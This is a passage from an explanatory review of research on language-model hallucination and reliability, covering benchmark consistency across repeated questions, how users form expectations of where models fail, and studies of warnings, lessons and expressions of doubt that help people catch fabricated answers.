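*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how much a result can change when a tester repeats or slightly alters a question. The final test has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill, for instance with different names or a different picture. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times.

They then estimated how likely a model is to answer correctly four times in a row on all four questions in a family, 16 answers altogether. If a model answers a question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

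C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. The score for a family is the product of this fraction over its four questions. Suppose that a model makes one mistake in 24 attempts. Three of the questions have a fraction of 1, and the fourth has C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15. The family score is therefore 33%, even though the model was right 96% of the time.

| Model | Correct on a single attempt | All 16 answers correct |
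|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it got right on only some attempts. Someone who tries a question once can't tell which kind it is.

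Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on the four questions had been unrelated, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in about 77% of families. It actually did so in 80.5%. Among the 12 best models, most families with any error had errors on only one of the four questions.

But different models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same one, while the other three caused few errors. Something about that question must have made it hard, beyond the skill it was meant to test. So even if a model is bad at spatial reasoning on average, that may be a poor guide to how it will do on the next spatial question.

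About 73% of the wrong answers in this test came from misreading an image, so most of the errors are not fabrications. In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question or accepted a false premise. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. Comparing variants of a question this closely would also be useful for rare facts and citations. Failures may cluster more there, since a model that has never encountered a person's birthday will lack that fact however the user asks.

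Repeated runs of AA-Omniscience gave much steadier totals. Jackson and colleagues ran the benchmark ten times on a sample of models and found standard deviations below 0.005. They probably mean the index before it is multiplied by 100, which would make the limit half a point. They therefore run each model only once for its published score.

A steady total doesn't require steady answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a model had a 50% chance of being right and a 50% chance of being wrong on a share q of the 6,000 questions, and answered the rest identically every time, the standard deviation would be

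100 × √(q / 6,000)

This equals half a point when q is 0.15. A model could therefore answer 900 of the questions at random and still produce an index as steady as those Jackson and colleagues observed. The total is a sound basis for comparing models, but a single run cannot show which facts a model reliably gets right.

*MSQA* also measured how much answers vary by asking each question up to 32 times. One score counted a question as correct if any answer was right, and the other only if every answer was right. The gap between the two scores widened with more attempts.

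In its ten-week audit, Full Fact looked for changes over a longer period. Its staff assessed consistency, factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, up-to-date information, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political subjects. In one of the few clear failures of consistency, a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

Full Fact tested finished products, which makes its audit closer to what a user experiences. But if an answer changes, the audit can't show whether the cause was chance, a new web page or an update to the chatbot. The 22 questions that staff graded are also too few to compare subjects.

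### New versions, settings and question sets

A map of weak areas can become outdated within months. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than Fable 5.1 in all four parts of *Humanity's First Exam*, but by very different amounts:

| All 16 answers correct | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following rules | 70.8% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning and language | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Space and position | 33.4% | 74.3% |
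| Images | 30.5% | 62.4% |

Questions about space and position were one of Fable 5.1's clearest weaknesses. Fable 5.2's performance on them is much closer to its performance on other text and reasoning tasks, although the estimate comes from only 27 families and could be off by more than 15 points. A user who learned to avoid such questions with the older model would now be too cautious.

Users don't always know which version of a model they are using. Before Kelly and colleagues ran their final tests, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

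Changing the reasoning setting can also change where a model is weakest. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's setting from high to low, the share of mathematics and rule-following families with all 16 answers correct fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. The share for images barely changed, from 69.9% to 66.8%, so the model's weakest area shifted from images to mathematics. Many chatbots decide for themselves how much to reason, so a published score at the highest setting may not reflect the answers users get.

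Results carry over well between similar sets of questions. When version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience came out, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on its public and private questions. The two sets of index scores correlated at 0.991, although the company had chosen the public questions to match the private ones.

Benchmarks from different developers agree less closely. In Kalai and colleagues' test on SimpleQA, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were equally accurate. Of the questions they did not answer correctly, GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 86% and Grok 4 to 92%, so GPT-5 seemed slightly less inclined to guess.

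GPT-5 and Grok 4 also had equal accuracy on AA-Omniscience, at 39%, but the order of their hallucination rates reversed, with GPT-5 at 81% and Grok 4 at 64%. The two evaluations cover different topics and may have used different model settings. AA-Omniscience also tells models to admit when they don't know, and Grok 4 may have followed that instruction more readily than GPT-5. If so, part of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the instructions, and the results would change again in a chat where the user gives none.

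## How people form expectations of where a model will fail

Most people try a chatbot on a few questions, rather than look up benchmark scores, to decide what it seems to be good at. They then rely on that mental model. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, reviewed research on how people make decisions with language models and named the user's mental model as one of the main influences.

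A user can avoid relying on a wrong answer either by predicting that the model will probably fail and looking elsewhere, or by noticing the error after reading the answer. Some people can do only one of these. A librarian may know that models often invent references but be unable to tell a real chemistry paper from an invented one, while a chemist may recognise the invented paper at once without having expected it.

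Most experiments on these two skills count every wrong answer, often to multiple-choice questions, so their results concern errors in general, not just fabrication.

### From one answer to the next

Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be good at history, and right 90% of the time, or bad at it, and right 30% of the time. The user therefore expects a 60% chance of a right answer. If the model answers a question about a famous battle correctly, the probability that it is good at history rises to 0.45/0.60, or 75%, and the expected chance of a right answer to the next history question rises to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30% = 75%. A wrong answer would lower that chance to 37.5%.

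If the next question is when a particular village hall opened, the real chance of a correct answer may be close to zero, because the date may appear nowhere in the model's training text. The user's arithmetic is correct, but the user wrongly assumes that being good at history covers both questions.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the step from one answer to the next prediction the human generalization function. They write it as

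b(x | x′, f)

which is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, after the person has seen its answer to another question x′. The change in belief is

Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

where b(x | f) is the belief before seeing that answer. In the history example, Δ is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15. People don't have to follow the rules of probability as the imagined user did. The function describes whatever inferences they actually make.

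### Nineteen thousand judgements

Vafa and colleagues measured these inferences in an online survey. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name the model. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU, a benchmark covering academic and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements.

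For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Most people, for example, learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from its correct answer about a television comedy. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and then asked mostly about those.

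They tested the predictions on 492 new question pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's beliefs and one that didn't, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 60%, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 69%. GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 64%.

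People's inferences are therefore fairly regular, and much of the pattern can be predicted from the wording of the questions. But the 81% is probably higher than it would be for ordinary pairs, because the researchers drew the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of BERT's earlier predictions, which leaves out the pairs that are hardest to classify.

Wrong answers changed people's minds more often than right ones. On random pairs, BERT's average predicted probability of a change of belief was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a simple question about colours did little to raise people's confidence in the answer to a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered it.

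Some participants explained their reasoning. One wrote, "This question is just math, it should know", and another, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". A third assumed a model would do badly on questions people could answer by searching online. These are rules of thumb about what is easy for computers and what one failure implies for the next question.

### Why a better model can do worse

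A benchmark gives every model the same questions, but users choose which questions to ask each one. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

The term h(x | f) is the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A more capable model answers more questions correctly, but it may also lead the user to choose questions it is more likely to get wrong.

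In their example, two models always get arithmetic right. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the easier single-variable kind. Suppose there are 100 questions of each type. The user of model A soon learns its limits, asks only the 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The user of model B sees it solve some multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all the maths, asks all 300 questions and gets wrong answers to a third of them.

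Model B has still given its user 200 right answers, so the comparison depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, both users end up with a net gain of 100. If it does three times as much harm, model B's user ends up with a net loss of 100. Model B would do no harm if it declined the single-variable questions, because the user's mistaken inference matters only when the model answers.

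Vafa and colleagues also prove that this reversal is possible for any two models, as long as the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets something right. They do so by giving the better model a question it fails and the worse model one it can answer, so the proof doesn't show that users cause reversals in practice.

To estimate how users might fare, the researchers compared eight models' answers with the beliefs that people would probably have formed. The score for each model is

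(sum of b over right answers + α × sum of (1 − b) over wrong answers) / (number right + α × number wrong)

where α is the cost of a wrong answer relative to the value of a right one. Someone with that cost should use the model only when b exceeds α/(1 + α), the same relation between penalty and confidence as in Kalai and colleagues' grading scheme. A threshold of 99% means that a wrong answer costs 99 times what a right one is worth.

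| Score (higher is better) | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold and the worst at 99%. People see a capable model give more right answers, so they become more confident in its answers to every question they consider related, including the ones it will get wrong.

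The effect is small, however. At the 99% threshold, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is close to the average of 1 − b over the questions a model failed. The figures imply that people would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca each slightly more than a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, with a difference of only a percentage point or two between the models. Each score comes from 500 sampled pairs, so chance might explain that gap. The beliefs are also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer. Real users see many answers, and nobody in this part of the study chose what to ask.

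Individual mistakes are easier to interpret. After Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question that required a calculation, people were more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked which footballers had swapped places in one puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

### Judging models as if they were people

Inferences like these are usually right when they are about people. Someone who can do calculus can nearly always add. In a small follow-up with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues showed participants answers from both people and models without saying which were which. Participants predicted the next answer better when it came from a person than when it came from a model.

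Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They describe it with the formula

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). Suppose that 80% of people fail a problem but the model would fail it only 20% of the time. A user with λ = 0.5 will treat it as a problem with a difficulty of 50%.

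To test for projection, the researchers needed tasks whose difficulty for people didn't predict the model's results. They used 414 multiple-choice maths problems from international school tests and measured difficulty as the share of adults who got each one wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, from those nearly everyone solved to those hardly anyone did.

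The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person.

| Average predicted chance of success | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| For a person | about 85% | about 30% |
| For ChatGPT | about 90% | about 65% |
| ChatGPT's actual results | about 80% | about 80% |

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of answering correctly, which was very close to its real accuracy. But they overestimated its accuracy on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their predictions for ChatGPT fell about half as steeply with difficulty as their predictions for people, though this may be because they thought ChatGPT was better at maths overall. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, predictions for people fell almost exactly as steeply as predictions for ChatGPT.

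Projection also affected what people learned from an answer. After seeing ChatGPT succeed, participants raised their predictions more if the problem was hard for people. The increase was about 13 percentage points larger for a problem with a human failure rate 80 points higher. After seeing it fail, they lowered their predictions more if the problem was easy for people, though this effect was smaller. Neither inference was justified here, because ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to how hard the problems were for people.

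Experience corrected the mistake only partly. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems to either a person or an AI and saw each result. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones. After 60 rounds, 55% of the participants chose that policy, and 34% gave everything to the AI. More of them chose correctly when the AI looked less like a person. The researchers had picked the success rates to make giving everything to the AI a likely error, and it lowered the number of right answers only slightly. On ten easy and ten hard problems, the best policy yields 14.4 right answers on average and using only the AI yields 13.2.

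Projection can also make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and children. Most of its answers were very useful, but the researchers showed parents real mistakes it had made. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. In the researchers' example, someone asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable misreading, while advice on baby food would be a strange one. After seeing strange mistakes, 39% of participants chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after understandable ones.

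People may therefore become too cautious after a strange mistake and not cautious enough after an understandable one. An invented reference seems understandable because a wrong title with a real author and journal looks like a slip of memory, although the title may not be based on any real paper.

### When human difficulty is a useful guide

How hard a task is for people is still an unreliable guide to how hard it is for models, even now that ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date. In Kelly and colleagues' 2026 test, models tended to do worse on the kinds of task that people did better on. Watson and colleagues' work on wording also suggests that what confuses people doesn't necessarily confuse models.

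Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found more support for using people's expectations of difficulty to predict where models fail. They tested 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting text. For each kind, they found a measure that matched people's expectations of difficulty, such as the number of letters in an anagram. In almost every case, models were right less often as difficulty rose.

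The range of questions probably explains much of the disagreement with Dreyfuss and Raux. School maths covers a narrow range, whereas Zhou and colleagues' additions went up to 100 digits and their science questions up to graduate level. Kelly and colleagues compared different kinds of task, such as counting objects and logical deduction. People can reasonably expect a model to make more errors on the longer of two additions, but feeling that a sum is easier than a picture puzzle gives them little idea of which one it will get wrong.

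The geography task typically asked for the largest city within a certain distance of another, and difficulty depended on how well known a city was. People struggle with obscure places because they have rarely come across them, and models struggle for much the same reason. Projection should therefore work better for rarely recorded facts than for school maths. It still fails for rare details about famous subjects, because the familiar name makes the question feel easy.

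Even when people could tell that a question was easy, they could not rely on the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for a level of difficulty below which a model made no errors and found almost none. The main exception was GPT-4 on easier science questions. Newer models had improved mostly on harder problems and still failed on some simple ones. The paper gives the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92".

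The models also became less likely to abstain as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. GPT-4 hardly ever declined to answer. When models failed to give a correct answer, a growing share of those failures were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Abstentions help users learn a model's limits because each one marks a question it can't answer. A user who sees only confident answers has to find those limits by checking them.

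In an online supplement, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by models from later in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They picked these failures as examples, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often models fail this way. Current models differ much more in how often they abstain. Gemini 4 Argon declines to answer far more often than Claude Fable 5.1.

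### Confidence after reading an answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people could spot errors in models' answers. Participants marked each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, or said they were unsure. They often marked wrong answers as correct, and they didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, even though they could recognise a hard question.

People checking model answers did well only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Anyone can compare the letters of "quoting" with those of "ngiotuq". Most fabrications, such as a made-up birthday, can't be checked just by looking at them.

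Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured people's confidence in a model's answers and the model's own confidence in them. The final version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, on multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini on short trivia questions.

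The model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen option or, for trivia questions, to the statement that its answer was true. Users don't normally see these probabilities. Participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was correct.

The researchers compared the two kinds of confidence in two ways:

- **Calibration error.** They grouped answers by stated confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. If people give 90% to 20 answers and 12 are right, the error for that group is 30 percentage points. The overall figure is an average, weighted by the size of each group.
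- **Discrimination.** They took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had received more confidence. Pure guessing would give 50%.

On both measures, people did worse than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, they mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. The differences in discrimination were large:

| Right answer receives more confidence | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
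|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations conveyed very little of it. A calibrated model can therefore still mislead users if its wording is equally confident whether the probability of an answer is high or low.

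Longer explanations made this worse. The models wrote long explanations, short ones, or just the answer with a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People's confidence rose with length, but their discrimination did not improve. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with just the answer and the phrase, a difference small enough to be chance. People did respond to the words "I am not sure", which suggests one way to help them.

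These participants had little chance of catching errors through their own knowledge. Most lacked training in the subjects, and the instructions for the trivia questions told them not to look anything up. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time, so distrusting the model did not help them.

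The study also included far more questions on which the models were unsure than ordinary use would, because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence. As a result, GPT-3.5 answered 55% correctly. With a current model that is right 95% of the time, the same habits would produce a smaller gap on average, but users would still have trouble identifying the 5% of answers that are wrong.

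*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) gives a similar account of how users check answers. Under time pressure, they rely on whether an answer sounds right and is coherent. This is a poor test for fabrication because errors become harder to find as the language improves.

### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Knowing the subject should help a user catch errors, and a large field experiment tested professionals on work they knew well. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave realistic assignments to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The model was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Their "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks of seemingly similar difficulty on which it makes their work worse. The research first circulated in September 2023 and appeared in a journal in March 2026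 (Harvard Business School, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026).

About half the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 steps that suited GPT-4. The other half used figures and interviews to solve a business problem, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would need human guidance to get it right. In each half, some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts.

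| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: average quality, out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: coherence rating | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Business problem: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

GPT-4 considerably improved work on the shoe project. On the business problem, the two groups with GPT-4 were correct less often than the group without it, by an average of about 19 percentage points. This appears in the paper's summary as "19% less likely", but relative to the 84% scored by the group without GPT-4, the drop is about 22%. The introduction to prompts did not help with this problem. The group that received it scored lower than the other GPT-4 group, though the difference may be partly due to chance.

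The consultants who used GPT-4 finished sooner, and graders found their work more coherent, but more of their answers were wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they read would have preferred the less accurate groups. But the coherence ratings average right and wrong answers together, so they don't show that the wrong answers alone read better.

The experiment is only indirect evidence that people misjudge which tasks suit AI, though it is often cited for that claim. The consultants did not choose their assignment, and the published comparison doesn't use predictions from them about whether GPT-4 would succeed. They did decide how far to rely on its output, and many relied on it when they could have solved the problem themselves. This is stronger evidence that people fail to catch errors than that they fail to predict them. It also comes from a single task that the researchers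 designed to be difficult for one model, so it can't show how often professionals encounter such tasks. Current models may well solve it.

### Novices, frequent users and subject experts

Frequent chatbot users have seen more failures, so they can probably better predict when a model will fail. Subject expertise probably helps later, once the model has answered and the expert can compare the answer with what they know.

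Frequent users seem to interpret failures differently from novices. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react to nonsensical hallucinations. People who had a background in computer science or used language models heavily treated a strange response as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had done it of its own accord, found it uncanny and became more afraid of AI in general. Seeing the response as an error helps a user learn which types of question to avoid, in a way that a general fear of AI does not.

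That study concerned obvious nonsense, but an invented court case looks plausible. Heavy users who never check the answers may even learn to trust the model when they shouldn't, because someone who has accepted 50 invented references without opening them will remember them as successes.

Subject experts are better at spotting errors, but still not reliable. The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment were working in their own field, and even the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study missed some subtle errors in answers about their own papers. Most participants in the studies by Steyvers and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues had no special knowledge, so those studies may understate what experts can catch.

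Vafa and colleagues estimated one generalization function for everybody, so their survey can't show whether experienced users draw better inferences. They also warn that the function may change as people learn more about language models. They ran the survey when GPT-4 was among the best models available, and today's users may reason differently.

### Which rules of thumb still hold

Developers give little guidance on what their systems do badly, as Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out, so users learn by trial and error and by swapping advice online. Some of the rules they pick up were never true, and others were true of models since replaced.

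| Rule of thumb | How it fits current evidence |
|---|---|
| "Don't trust its citations" | Sound, but with search the danger shifts from invented sources to misreported ones. |
| "It can't do arithmetic" | Out of date for the best models when they reason at length, but less so at low reasoning settings. |
| "Be careful with obscure subjects" | Sound but incomplete, since rarely recorded details about famous people are also risky. |
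| "If it's easy for me, it's easy for the model" | Unreliable, especially between different kinds of task. |
| "It got the last one right, so it knows the subject" | Weak. The next question may depend on a fact that the model lacks. |
| "An exact answer must have come from somewhere" | Wrong. Invented answers are often exact. |
| "It never admits that it doesn't know" | Out of date for some models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, and still close to true of others. |

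Someone who learned about checking citations from early chatbots may still check only whether a paper exists. When an answer is written with search, the user also needs to open the source and find the claim in it.

The rule against using language models for arithmetic was sound for early models but is now outdated. Those models failed at sums as simple as 20 + 183, and Zhou and colleagues note that this at least made them predictable, because nobody used them for addition. A user who still avoids all arithmetic loses a useful tool. If such a user is surprised by a correct sum, they may also trust the model's dates and references more, even though the model works out sums and recalls dates in different ways.

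Beliefs about how well models handle simple language tasks have also become outdated. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements as Well or Better* revisits an earlier claim that people understand deliberately tricky sentences better than models do. Participants did well only when they could reread the sentences while answering. When they couldn't, they did worse than several of the models. GPT-5 and o1-mini made no mistakes.

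A recent failure can mislead as easily as an old one if the user saw it only once. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task, and several that looked excellent on one run failed completely on another. A user who saw only one run would trust or avoid such a model depending on which run it was. Asking the same question again in a new conversation takes little time and shows whether the first result was typical, but it won't catch a model that invents the same answer both times.

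## What helps people anticipate fabricated answers

People can correct mistaken beliefs about where a model is weak through experience, teaching, or watching for signs of error in its answers. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in short online experiments.

### Better judgement or just less trust

An intervention that makes people reject more wrong answers may simply make them reject more answers of all kinds. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. A user who has heard that AI is unreliable and rejects 30% of the answers at random will, on average, reject 6 wrong answers and 24 right ones. A user who has learned that the model invents citations might reject 14 wrong answers and 4 right ones.

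These cases differ in the gap between how often the user accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. The generally distrustful user accepts 70% of each, so the gap is zero. The user who knows about citations accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

### Learning from experience

People learn about a model's errors from experience only if they find out which answers were wrong. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers are wrong and a user checks one answer in twenty. After 100 answers, about a third of such users (0.8⁵, or 33%) would have found no errors in their five checks, even though each had received about 20 wrong answers. Users also learn almost nothing from five checks about which kinds of question are risky.

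People probably don't check answers at random. If they look up only the references that seem odd, they will miss the most convincing fabrications. Some people discover a fabrication too late, such as a lawyer who learns that a case doesn't exist when a judge asks for a copy.

Experiments can remove these obstacles by showing people the result every time, but many of them still learn slowly. After 60 rounds of feedback in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, only 55% of participants had found the best way to divide problems between a person and an AI.

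*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes similar results from an earlier study. Participants had to work out and describe the kinds of case in which a simulated AI did especially badly or well. Only half described them accurately, and those who did made significantly better decisions with the AI. More attentive people may have done better at both tasks, so this doesn't prove that the descriptions caused the better decisions.

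### Telling people where a system fails

Developers can spare users this work by describing the AI's weak areas. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, with 225 people across three tasks: detecting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person labelled 30 items. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's suggestions. Others saw the suggestions and, on ten items of kinds the AI handled badly, a notice describing the weakness, such as that it confused two kinds of bird 80% of the time.

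The researchers used a simulated AI, which let them control its errors. It was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and 3 of the 10 weak ones.

On the reviews and the birds, people with the notices did significantly better than people working alone, but not on the satellite images, where people already scored about 90% without help. The notices did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the tasks compared with the AI's suggestions alone.

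The notices helped most when people were identifying two species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's suggestions did worse on these than people with no AI, and the notices removed that disadvantage. A notice that the AI was bad at judging very short reviews didn't help, probably because people couldn't judge them either. For a chatbot, a warning about invented references is useful because the user can look them up, but a warning about unreliable answers on local history is less useful to someone with no other source.

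Cabrera and colleagues also found signs that the notices made people rely more on the AI for the other items, where it was usually right, but the notices did not change how much people said they trusted it. Both results suggest that the notices helped people judge when to rely on the AI, rather than making them distrust it in general. In the two tasks where the notices helped, people who had them also improved with practice, by about 18 percentage points over the 30 reviews and 9 points over the 30 birds. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated.

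Mozannar and colleagues taught participants an AI's weak areas in a series of lessons. An algorithm searched past decisions for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. In each lesson, participants tried an example from one group and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the group's description, how well people and the AI did on it, and advice to use or ignore the AI. Participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

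The researchers tried the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos, with help from an image-recognition program. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. Some people saw on-screen recommendations to use or ignore the AI, either instead of the lessons or in addition to them.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple choice |
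|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| The same, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| The same, with recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| The same, with both | 79.9% | 73.7% |

Lessons significantly improved results on the traffic-light task, which had about 50 people per condition. Lessons built from another algorithm's groups did not, so the choice of what to teach seems to matter. The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Recommendations alone may have made people less accurate, though that drop could be due to chance.

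Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons failed with GPT-3.5 because its knowledge far exceeded the participants' and its explanations sometimes contained expressions of doubt. Participants without lessons also saw a card describing the AI and its accuracy. The experiment therefore tested whether lessons help beyond the card, and the card may have helped on its own.

This is weak evidence about today's chatbots, since it comes from one 2023 model and 15 questions per person. A lesson on a narrower weakness, such as invented page numbers, might work better than one on a whole school subject. General training in using AI can also fail to address the problem, as the introduction to prompting did for the consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study.

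### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Many chatbots display a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes. The reminder is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't show users which answers to doubt. At best it prompts them to check, but Cabrera and colleagues note that people start to ignore messages that appear constantly.

A model can express more doubt in some answers than in others, and people respond strongly to it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Such phrases help people tell correct answers from wrong ones only if the model uses the doubtful phrases mainly when it is likely to be wrong.

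Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers, suggests first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the experiment behind this advice, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search assistant, which was right half the time. For some participants, the assistant expressed doubt in a randomly chosen half of its answers, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

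People who saw the assistant's answers with no expression of doubt got 64% of the questions right, compared with 74% for people who had no assistant. When the answers included first-person doubt, people got 73% right. When the doubt was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", they got 68% right, which was not significantly better than with no expression of doubt.

Among people who saw first-person doubt, accuracy was 52% when the assistant gave a wrong answer with doubt and 44% when it gave one without. When its answer was right, their accuracy was 89% with doubt and 92% without. Doubt expressed at random can help people catch wrong answers because it leads them to check. They reported searching the internet for 34% of the doubtful answers and 23% of the others.

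The benefit of expressing doubt depends on the assistant being wrong often. Suppose a better model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly but expresses doubt about every answer. If doubt had the same effects, people would lose about 2.9 correct answers through needless distrust and gain only 0.4 by catching errors. Microsoft warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

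A model should therefore express doubt selectively. This seems possible, because Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to its answers help distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested other features that users might treat as signs of reliability. They gave 308 American adults eight hard questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

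| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

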